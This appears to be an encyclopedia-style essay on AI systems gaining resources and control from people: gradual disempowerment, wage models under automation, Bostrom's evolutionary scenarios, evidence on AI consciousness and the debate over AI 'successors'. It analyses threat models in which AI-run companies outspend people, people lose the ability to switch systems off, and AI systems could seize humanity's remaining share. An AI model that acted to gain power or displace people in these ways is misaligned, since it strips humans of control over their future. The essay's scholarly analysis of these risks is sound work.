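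These are changes between models, and consecutive leaders can come from the same company. OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days, then GPT-5 led for 61 days until GPT-5 Pro replaced it. OpenAI therefore held the lead for at least 119 days in a row, so turnover looks much faster when counted by model than by company.

Some changes in the lead may also be due to chance. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI later recalculated the scores as 161.00 for Claude Fable 5 and 161.29 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which put GPT-5.5 Pro back ahead, although neither model had changed.

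The index measures a model's ability, not how widely people use it, so a model can keep gaining users after it loses the lead and stay in service long afterwards. Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, led for at most 58 days. Anthropic retired it in January 2026, nearly two years after its release.

Retirement does not have to be permanent either. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A retired model may have no instances, but like a dormant seed, it could be run again.

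## Resources and decisions passing from people to AI systems

People could lose control of their future even if their numbers never fell. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what people do. Russell asks whether people could keep their power and independence alongside more intelligent machines.

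A species can grow in number without controlling its own future, as mountain gorillas have. There were a few hundred in the 1980s and there are now more than 1,000, largely because people pay for rangers and vets. The gorillas could do nothing if the money ran out. The analogy to people and AI is limited because gorillas did not design humans and never had a chance to test them or switch them off. It illustrates what losing control would mean, but it is not evidence that people will lose it.

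### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could give up their influence through many small decisions, each of which looks sensible. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, as 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at more and more work, including making decisions.
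2. Companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind, so most of them switch.
3. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people. As the need shrinks, so does this reason to serve them.
4. People can't easily use one institution to repair another, because all of them are changing in the same direction.

The first two steps may take longer than they seem to. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. A worker who loses a job at that stage loses it to another person, and employers still need people. But such a stage can end, as it did in chess. In the mid-2000s, teams of people and programs could beat the best programs playing alone, but today the human partner adds little or nothing.

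The third step works differently in each institution. In the economy, people have influence as workers, customers and owners. Automation threatens their influence as workers directly, and their influence as customers indirectly, because people without wages buy less. But shareholders who do no work can still vote on who runs the company. The third step is therefore most worrying for people who own little, at least while courts enforce property rights.

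Culture has always depended on people to make it and pass it on, so a custom that ruined everyone who followed it would tend to die out. AI systems can now produce songs and arguments, and could pass ideas to one another. As long as people are the audience, their choices still shape what spreads, but this is only a partial safeguard, as the popularity of GPT-4o's flattery showed.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI revenue to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or other resources and so has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is more worrying for countries with weaker institutions. The need for soldiers may matter more than the need for taxes, because soldiers can refuse orders and an automated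 army might have nobody who could. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so the trend could split or reverse.

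This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Workers who opposed earlier technologies could strike, but a strike has little effect on an employer who no longer needs workers. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while institutions still depend on people. Jedlička also thinks expecting very advanced AI could be enough to cause severe social conflict, so his alternative futures are not necessarily safer.

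### When a smaller share is a loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also become less able to get what they need. People can lose relative influence while growing richer. Suppose an economy's output grows twentyfold while people's share falls from 60% to 6%. The rest goes to AI-run companies that spend their income on their own growth. The human population stays the same, and people and companies alike spend 20% of their income on renting land.

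| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 2,000 |
| People's share | 60% | 6% |
| People's income | 60 | 120 |
| AI-run companies' income | 40 | 1,880 |
| Land that people rent, out of 100 plots | 60 | 6 |

People's income has doubled, so they can buy twice as much of anything whose price has not changed. But the supply of land is fixed, and total spending on it has risen twentyfold, so each plot costs 20 times as much. People now spend twice as much on land and get a tenth as much land as before.

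Whether they are better off depends on how much land matters to them. Economists often use Cobb-Douglas preferences to describe people who always spend a fixed fraction of their income on something. If people with these preferences spend 20% of their income on land, they end up as well off as if they had 10% more of everything. If they spend 30%, it is as if they had 19% less, although their income has doubled. At about 23%, they are as well off as before. Energy would raise the same problem if its supply were fixed, but people and AI systems can build more power stations.

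People would lose less if they owned land. If they owned 60% of the land but received only 6% of all other income, rent would raise their share of total income to about 17%, and they could afford to occupy about 17 plots.

The example also assumes that spending on land keeps pace with output, which may be wrong. In Song's model (*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, 2026), automation raises rents only if people spend less on automated goods as a result. If these goods become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, they spend half as much on them and can bid more for land. If they buy 20 times as many, they have less left for land and rents fall. The result is tentative because Song relied heavily on AI tools and states that the proofs still need a manual check.

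Having a smaller share of the money can weaken people politically even when they can buy everything they want. Before the change, people could outspend the AI-run companies on lobbying, campaigns and lawsuits by 60 to 40. Afterwards, people have twice as much money as before, but the companies can outspend them by nearly 16 to one. Laws that limit political spending would reduce this advantage, but the companies could spend money to change those laws.

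People also need some assurance that nobody will later take what they have. A smaller share has one advantage, because others gain less by seizing it. Taking all of people's income would have raised the companies' income by 150% before the change, compared with only about 6% afterwards. But people would also have fewer ways to defend themselves, and even a small yearly risk of losing their share would add up over a century.

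### Economic models of wages

Economists have modelled whether wages would rise while labour's share of income fell. Labour's share is only part of the human share, because people also earn income from the companies, land and computers they own.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks. People can do all of these tasks, machines can do some, and the economy needs every one. Wages are high while the tasks that only people can do are a bottleneck. Automation removes bottlenecks, but it also leads people to invest in more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The effect on wages depends on which happens faster. The table below uses the paper's production formula and starting values, with the number of workers held constant.

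| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 80% | 46 | 9.3 | 6.88 | 74% |
| 100% | 46 | 23.5 | 0.50 | 2% |

If automation rises to 80%, wages fall by more than half when capital does not grow, but rise to almost five times their starting level when capital grows tenfold. Once machines can do every task, however, the wage is 0.50 no matter how much capital there is, because an extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine.

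Korinek and Suh simulate how wages change under several automation scenarios. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves many difficult tasks to people, wages collapse but start to recover after about nine years. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain for people. Reserving jobs such as judge or priest for people could have a similar effect.

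When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the scenario where they would otherwise have kept rising. After about 25 years, a worker earns no more than a machine.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines the long run, assuming that computers can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. In the simplest version of his model, output approaches

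Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to reproduce everything that people do at work, and A is the output from each unit. Total wages are A × H, so they stop growing, while output keeps rising with Q. Labour's share is H/(Q + H). If Q equals H, labour gets half of all income, and if Q is 99 times as large, labour gets 1%.

Restrepo argues that computers will eventually have to do some of every essential kind of work, even where people have a comparative advantage, because a growing economy needs more of each kind and the number of human workers is fixed. People may be left with work that the economy could grow without, such as hospitality or live performance, but the cost of replacing them still caps their wages.

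By his own figures, this long run could be distant. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and a human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. Labour's share would fall much sooner if reproducing someone's work took far less computing than their brain does, but nobody knows how much it would take.

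Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no computing power, because otherwise some workers could do better by leaving the AI economy and producing things the old way. The wage in Korinek and Suh's model falls from 1.40 to 0.50, which is consistent with this proof because 0.50 is also the wage in their model when no tasks are automated. The proof does not guarantee that wages will stay above today's level, nor does it guarantee each worker's wage. It can also fail if workers who leave need land or energy that the AI economy can outbid them for.

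Newer work is more optimistic about automation that stops well short of replacing everyone. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) likewise finds, with its standard settings, that more AI raises wages but raises output faster, so workers' share of output falls.

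Like Restrepo, Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets. Even if these results hold, people could still be harmed by a government that no longer needs their taxes or consent, which is the possibility that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

### Carrying out decisions and making them

An AI system may use a resource on someone's behalf. Suppose an investor lets an AI agent trade with $1 million. The agent chooses every trade, but the investor sets the goal and can take the money back tomorrow, so she still controls it. Now suppose a bank's AI system recommends 1,000 loan decisions a day and one employee must approve each of them. In an eight-hour day, he has about 29 seconds per loan, so in practice the system makes most of the decisions, even though he formally makes them all.

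According to *Who's in Charge?*, deferring to AI is disempowering only if it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole societies. People often delegate decisions but can still change the goals and the rules, and they are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

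People could lose the ability to take decisions back from AI systems without noticing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how companies might need more AI to keep up with operations that AI already runs, while their employees forget how to do the work themselves. A manager might still have the authority to switch the system off, but doing so could shut down the company.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger, for instance, can reach the right city without knowing how to fly the plane. But passengers rely on regulators and courts that can punish an airline, and people would need something similar for AI systems. Otherwise, people would be more like the mountain gorillas, who have what they need only as long as humans provide it.

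### Current indicators

Most available figures measure how much AI systems do or use, and few measure what they decide:

- **Labour share.** Workers received about 54% of output in the US nonfarm business sector in late 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest share since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, long before today's AI systems, and the rest of the income still goes mostly to people.
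- **Electricity.** The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Most of that was for ordinary computing, and people owned the data centres.
- **Code.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The company reported this figure itself, and writing a line of code is different from deciding what to build.
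- **AI research.** In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. This comes closest to measuring decisions, but people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
- **Use by firms.** The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). A firm that drafts emails with AI counts as much as one that lets AI set its prices.

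Together these figures show that AI systems are doing much more work, especially at the companies that build them. They don't show how often people overrule the systems or how hard it would be to stop using them. A company could report both, for instance by recording how many AI decisions its employees reverse and by running a department without AI for a week.

### Whether people and AI systems could coexist

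Even if AI systems had goals of their own, they might leave people alone. Species with conflicting interests often live side by side. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. People mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Optimists argue that a more capable AI system would find it easier to destroy people, but also easier to trade with them or get its resources elsewhere, so its capability alone is not a reason to expect it to destroy them.

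A common reply is that rivals coexist when their power is comparable. Suppose seizing a rival's territory is worth 50. If the rival can do damage worth 80 in return, the attacker loses 30 overall. If the rival can do damage worth only 10, the attacker gains 40 and will hold back only if peace is worth more than 40.

Peace can also last between parties with unequal power. People look after honeybees because they make honey and pollinate crops. But this kind of protection lasts only until there is a cheaper substitute, as when tractors replaced horses. Plankton are safe from deliberate attack because people seldom want the space plankton occupy. Competing species also coexist more easily when they depend on different resources. People and AI systems would both want land and electricity, so the large mammals that once lived where people now farm may be a better comparison for people than plankton.

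The number of peaceful relationships in nature is weak evidence that AI systems would live peacefully with people, because most pairs of species have little to fight over. Optimists are right that greater ability would make peaceful options easier for an AI system, as well as violent ones. But as AI systems become more capable relative to people, people would have less to offer them and less to threaten them with, and both changes make peace less likely.

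## Whether a future won by AI systems could be a success

AI systems could displace people and lead in numbers, control and persistence without any of the systems enjoying it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that ordinary competition could produce such a future without any sudden disaster.

### Bostrom's argument

Some people trust evolution to keep making things better because it has already produced minds and, with the help of culture, longer and richer lives. Bostrom thinks this record is weak evidence, because only a planet where intelligent life evolved has anyone on it to look back. Even a reliable trend could end. His own argument has four steps:

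1. The types that multiply fastest in future may not be conscious or enjoy anything.
2. Under open competition, those types take resources from the others.
3. Consciousness and enjoyment could therefore vanish while life becomes ever more complex and intelligent.
4. A group that protects them at the expense of its own growth falls behind its rivals, so only a power without rivals could protect them for long.

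Bostrom describes two scenarios involving uploads, which are human minds copied into software from detailed brain scans. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads save effort by paying specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions. More efficient competitors displace any upload that insists on doing these things itself. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules and huge networks of them. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, because it has wealth and technology but nobody to benefit.

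In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the winners are still conscious. But humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone multiply, so minds that do nothing but repetitive work replace those that take time off.

One remedy would be to stop such types from arising, but checking every software copy for errors wouldn't be enough, because minds also change by learning and by combining modules in new ways. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up their leisure. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which types do best, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising conscious minds.

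Suppose minds that outsource everything produce 100 units each, and complete, conscious minds produce 80. A country with equal numbers of both can take 10 units from each outsourcer and give 10 to each conscious mind. Every mind then has 90, so neither kind outgrows the other. But a neighbouring country with only outsourcers produces 100 units per mind instead of 90, so it grows faster, and selection now acts between countries rather than between individuals.

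This is why Bostrom thinks only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance of states, or even a moral code that enforces itself. He thinks nobody has strong reasons to rule out either scenario, though he does not claim that either is the likely one. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

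### Copies that sacrifice themselves

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes another type of agent that might win, a group of uploads copied from the same person. The members let others delete them whenever this helps the group. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

The simplest advantage comes from avoiding fatigue. A group can save an upload when it is most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If an ordinary upload averages 40% of its best performance once rest is included, and produces 100 units of work a day, the group can produce 250 on the same computer. It can then bid the computer's rent up to nearly the value of 250 units, which the ordinary upload can't afford.

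Superorganisms could also try out thousands of teaching methods on copies of one mind and keep only the copies that learned most. They could prevent disagreements by deleting each copy before its values could change. They might also be more willing to go to war. Individuals who care about their own survival would regard a surprise attack as a disaster if it destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of their own population, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses.

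The argument works only if some people would accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He notes that deletion is slightly different, because a deleted upload leaves behind siblings rather than a continuation of itself. But one willing and productive person would be enough, since that person could be copied any number of times.

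Superorganisms have mixed implications for Bostrom's conclusion. They could form a singleton more easily than people could, because rival groups could inspect each other with mixed teams of copies and then reset those copies so that they took no secrets back. But a singleton with terrible values would also be easier to form. Shulman suggests choosing and testing the earliest uploads carefully, since later ones would inherit their values.

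AI developers already start many instances from one set of weights and end them when a task is done. No one has to persuade the instances to accept this, so the practice can spread without selection for self-sacrifice.

### Whether consciousness and enjoyment are useful

Animals evolved consciousness, so it may do something that any successful mind needs. But it could be a by-product, or useful only to minds made of neurons, just as birds need feathers to fly and aeroplanes do not. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete people would be at least as conscious as they are, but he admits that this would be a matter of luck.

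The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AI might not be conscious, because everything would come easily to it and it wouldn't need conscious effort. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that life would not be easy for a superintelligence that had to compete with others. This is a good answer to Schneider's reason, but it shows only that a superintelligence would still face difficult tasks, not that it would have to be conscious to do them.

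Enjoyment might survive because it leads to behaviour that impresses others. A peacock's heavy tail shows that he is fit enough to carry it, and jokes and dancing may show similar things about people. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much of what people value. Many such displays attract mates, and uploaded minds could copy themselves without a mate. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays, just as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their watches. Displays that use up resources can also be worthless in themselves, as when rival chiefs at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

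Even if consciousness survives, it may not be pleasant. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that suffering seems to be important for rapid learning, so future minds might suffer whether or not they compete. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, thinks competition could make digital workers either enjoy their work more or be more afraid of doing it badly. Both would make them work harder, so selection for hard work alone would not favour the joyful workers over the fearful ones.

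### Whether the rich can afford to enjoy themselves

People today spend a lot on things that do not help them reproduce, and they have not died out. Bostrom attributes this to two temporary conditions: most people do not want as many children as possible, and humans reproduce slowly. Uploads could remove both limits. If a single upload were copied and the total doubled every week, there would be more than 8 billion after 33 weeks, and no economy could grow that fast.

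Growing wealth has a similar effect over a longer time. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends more on enjoyment and grows by 2%. After 500 years the second group's share has fallen from 50% to about 0.8%, but it is 20,000 times as rich as it was.

Whether a group that enjoys life has lost to efficient, unconscious rivals depends on what happens when growth ends. If courts still protect its property, it can go on enjoying itself indefinitely. Bostrom thinks the rivals would probably find a way to take what it has. Even if they didn't, he would call the outcome a disaster, because they would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. But he also accepts that such agents could benefit everyone else by increasing the total resources available. The loss is therefore only as large as what the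 group could have had without them.

Tomasik quotes a different answer from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. An agent that wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to gather resources as one that wants a universe full of copies of itself. It can compete just as hard now and use those resources for its goal later. In the example, if the second group also reinvested everything for 500 years, it would still have half the wealth and would be 2.6 million times as rich as at the start.

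This is a serious objection to Bostrom's second step, at least for agents that can plan that far ahead. Tomasik partly accepts it. He expects some far-sighted altruists to stay competitive, but thinks selection could remove altruism that depends on emotion, which is most altruism today. Patience also postpones enjoyment, so if competition never ends, the patient group never gets to spend what it has saved, and its members live much like the workers in Bostrom's second scenario.

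### Whether humanity can choose its future

The remaining question about Bostrom's argument is whether anyone could stop the competition. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the change to farming was probably an example, because farmers were often less healthy than foragers but took their land by outnumbering them.

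He names three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable but that nobody wants to see spread.
- Separate groups could agree to restrain themselves. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along one place each day. They enforced the system themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. Before ships could reach them, foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans had this kind of safety.

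If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who puts the three at 60%, 50% and 70% must accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. To get the product below 1%, she could be about 79% confident in each safeguard. If she also sees a 10% chance that people die out or lose power to AI systems first, the 21% falls to about 19%.

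The argument's weak point is the assumption that competition decides everything when the safeguards are missing. Countries have kept disadvantageous customs for centuries without a world government. Assadi's example is the strict regulation of nuclear power, which he considers safer than fossil fuels. He replies that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to eliminate such customs. If progress slows, a given set of practices could stay advantageous long enough to spread everywhere.

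AI might make it easier for humanity to choose its future. An AI system doesn't die and leave its work to successors who disagree with it, and its owners could restore an earlier version if its goals changed. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future if some group of people had decided what goals to give such systems. This is a low standard, because a dictator and his engineers would meet it. Assadi doesn't assume that an unchosen future would be bad, since evolution produced much of what people now value.

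### Competition as a source of purpose

If a singleton did end competition, people might have nothing difficult left to do. Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about finding meaning in a world where technology can provide almost anything instantly. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel doubts that this problem will arise, because once a single lineage reproduces exponentially, everyone else has to compete with it for space and energy, even those who don't want to reproduce.

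A simple calculation supports him on this point. A lineage that starts with one member and doubles every century would have about 10<sup>30</sup> members after 10,000 years. That is more than a billion billion members for every star in the Milky Way, and even light would cross only about a tenth of the galaxy in those 10,000 years. Schwitzgebel does not expect this competition to be hostile. It could reward cooperation, loyalty or artistic taste, and there would always be something important to strive for.

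But having something to strive for is not enough to make a life good. The workers in Bostrom's second scenario, for example, strive all the time. People can also find difficult goals without scarcity, because only one runner can win a race even if everyone is rich. Schwitzgebel himself mentions winning such contests as something technology cannot give to everyone.

### If the winners are conscious

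Bostrom's first scenario is bad because it has no conscious inhabitants, and he does not think it matters whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. If the winners are conscious and happy, their future might be better than one with only people in it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Each mind could run on fewer resources, think faster, feel more intense pleasure, or spend more of its time happy.

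Suppose a person's way of life uses 5,000 watts and a digital mind needs 50. The same power then supports 100 digital minds. If each experiences ten years for every year that passes, together they live through 1,000 years while the person lives through one. If every experienced year is equally good, the digital minds produce 1,000 times as much welfare. On the total view, they should get all the power. On the average view, adding digital minds raises the value of the world only if each of them lives better than people do.

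Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise could require little sacrifice. If digital minds get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%, this is almost the best possible result on the total view. If the economy has also grown a millionfold, people are 100 times as rich as before. This compromise is attractive, but somebody has to enforce it. The digital minds that most wanted to grow would have a reason to take the last 0.01%, and people might have no way to stop them.

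In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano considers which AI systems people could reasonably leave the future to. He separates this from whether a system deserves kindness. A toddler deserves care, but nobody would put one in charge of a country. Similarly, an AI system might be able to suffer and still want to fill the universe with something worthless. Christiano thinks some systems might be good successors even without sharing their makers' goals, for example if they had developed through a process much like human evolution. This matters because such a system might be easier to build than one that reliably does what people want.

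### Evidence on AI consciousness and welfare

All of this depends on whether AI systems can be conscious, and researchers disagree about what would count as evidence. Surveys show only what people believe. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public when AI systems would have subjective experience. The median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the public's medians were 30% and 60%. AI researchers know how the systems work, but most have no special knowledge of consciousness. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with more relevant expertise, whose median estimates were 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. However, people who study digital minds may be more inclined than others to think such minds are possible.

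In January 2026, Rethink Priorities, which also produced the estimates of animals' welfare ranges, published a model that combines evidence under several rival theories of consciousness. Rethink Priorities found that the evidence was against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively, and that it was much stronger against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s. Today's language models are far more capable than those of 2024, though greater ability may not make consciousness more likely.

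Developers have also begun to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when users kept asking for them. Three months later, the company let the model end persistently abusive conversations. These tests resemble those in which hens push open heavy doors to reach a nest, but a model, unlike a hen, has learned from billions of sentences how someone with preferences would behave. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal may show only that the training worked.

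Asking the models whether they are conscious is no more reliable. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release and found that its statements about its own consciousness changed dramatically with the conversation's framing. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15% to 20% chance of being conscious. This number could reflect what people have written about AI, or how Anthropic trained it to talk about itself.

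One experiment avoided part of this problem by checking a model's reports against a change researchers had made inside it. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In the best case, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests a limited, unreliable ability to report on internal states, but it doesn't show that being in those states feels like anything.

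No one knows how to add up AI welfare. If a model were conscious, 10,000 instances of it might be 10,000 subjects or one, and their lives might be good or bad. A developer that assesses its own models has a reason to avoid finding that they suffer, since that finding could be very expensive.

### The dispute over AI successors

Some people would welcome AI successors without waiting for this evidence. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, to whom people could leave the future as parents do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in 2025 that AI systems, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now:

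1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build AI that is more intelligent than people.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step is the same lack of coordination that worries Bostrom and Assadi. The fourth is less certain than it sounds, because the most intelligent people do not generally run countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence could matter more. Even if every step is true, the argument predicts succession without showing that it would be good. Bostrom had already pointed out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but nobody would have to welcome the result.

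Sutton has separate reasons for optimism. He thinks people should be proud of understanding intelligence well enough to design it, that humanity's record is poor, and that people can choose to regard AI systems as their children. Patel objects that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. He adds that someone who wanted change in Russia in the 1900s would have had good reason to ask what kind. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, but doubts that there are universal values everyone could agree to teach an AI system. Patel answers that parents don't need a complete theory of morality to teach their children honesty.

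Calling AI systems humanity's children also changes what we count as the human lineage, which would then survive even if every person died. Like the choice of names that can turn one fossil species into three, this affects the record of how long humanity lasted but makes no difference to the people who die.

Daniel Faggella, in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, looks for the kinds of intelligence that would deserve to steer the future. He calls them worthy successors, meaning beings with more ability and more moral value than all of humanity. He held a symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. According to in.gr's *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026), a Greek report on the movement, it drew people connected with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella's standard is harder to meet than Sutton's, because a system could be supremely capable and have no experiences.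 An interview with Schneider in his series, *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*, discusses this possibility.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with AI replacing humanity. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he could accept successors that were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about art and philosophy. But he then imagines aliens who meet all these conditions and are coming to kill everyone for the Earth's resources. Nearly everyone would want to fight them, and he does not think this is prejudice, just as it was not racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not replace people by force.

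This seems the strongest criticism, because it does not depend on whether the newcomers are better. A burglar who would enjoy a house more than its owner still has no right to it. The criticism does not apply to a future in which people choose to have fewer children and AI systems gradually take their place. Lavazza and Vilaça defend another exception in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They hold that people have absolute intrinsic value and should survive, but that if extinction became unavoidable, a successor might preserve that value and pass it on.

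*How to prevent the coming inhuman future* goes further than Alexander and makes a future's moral worth depend on whether it is recognisably human. One of its reasons is that present ethics would be hard to apply, since it is unclear what murder would mean for a mind with endless copies. Shulman's superorganisms raise the same difficulty. Being unable to judge such lives is a reason to be cautious about creating them, but it does not show that they would be worthless.

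Others criticise the movement's motives. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that these ideas spread because AI risk is painful to think about, and it is comforting to believe that replacing humanity would be heroic or inevitable. This may explain why some people hold the view, but a comforting belief can still be true. An essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* accuses successionists of a version of "might makes right". The charge fits those who argue only from AI's greater power, but not those who would reject a powerful successor that felt nothing.

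### By whose standard

Sutton asks people to step back from being human and take the point of view of the universe. McShea would answer that the universe has no preferences, so taking its point of view cannot settle the question.

Bostrom's uninhabited society is a failure by the standard of what people generally approve of. McShea defends this human standard by arguing that only humans can discuss it, but that defence would no longer hold if AI systems could argue about values. If those systems approved of a future that people found horrible, neither side could appeal to a neutral standard.

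This problem does not arise in the uninhabited society, because nobody there could consider the outcome good. The disagreement arises only if the winners can care about how things turn out. A utilitarian could then avoid favouring either side by counting equal welfare equally, whoever has it. But not everyone accepts that standard, and applying it would require measurements of AI welfare, which nobody has.

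The winners' approval would also be weak evidence of success, because their makers or their evolutionary history could have produced it. Buskell's example of a genocidal culture that approves of itself raises the same problem. A company could train an AI system today to say that a world without people would be a triumph, but that would give people no reason to agree.
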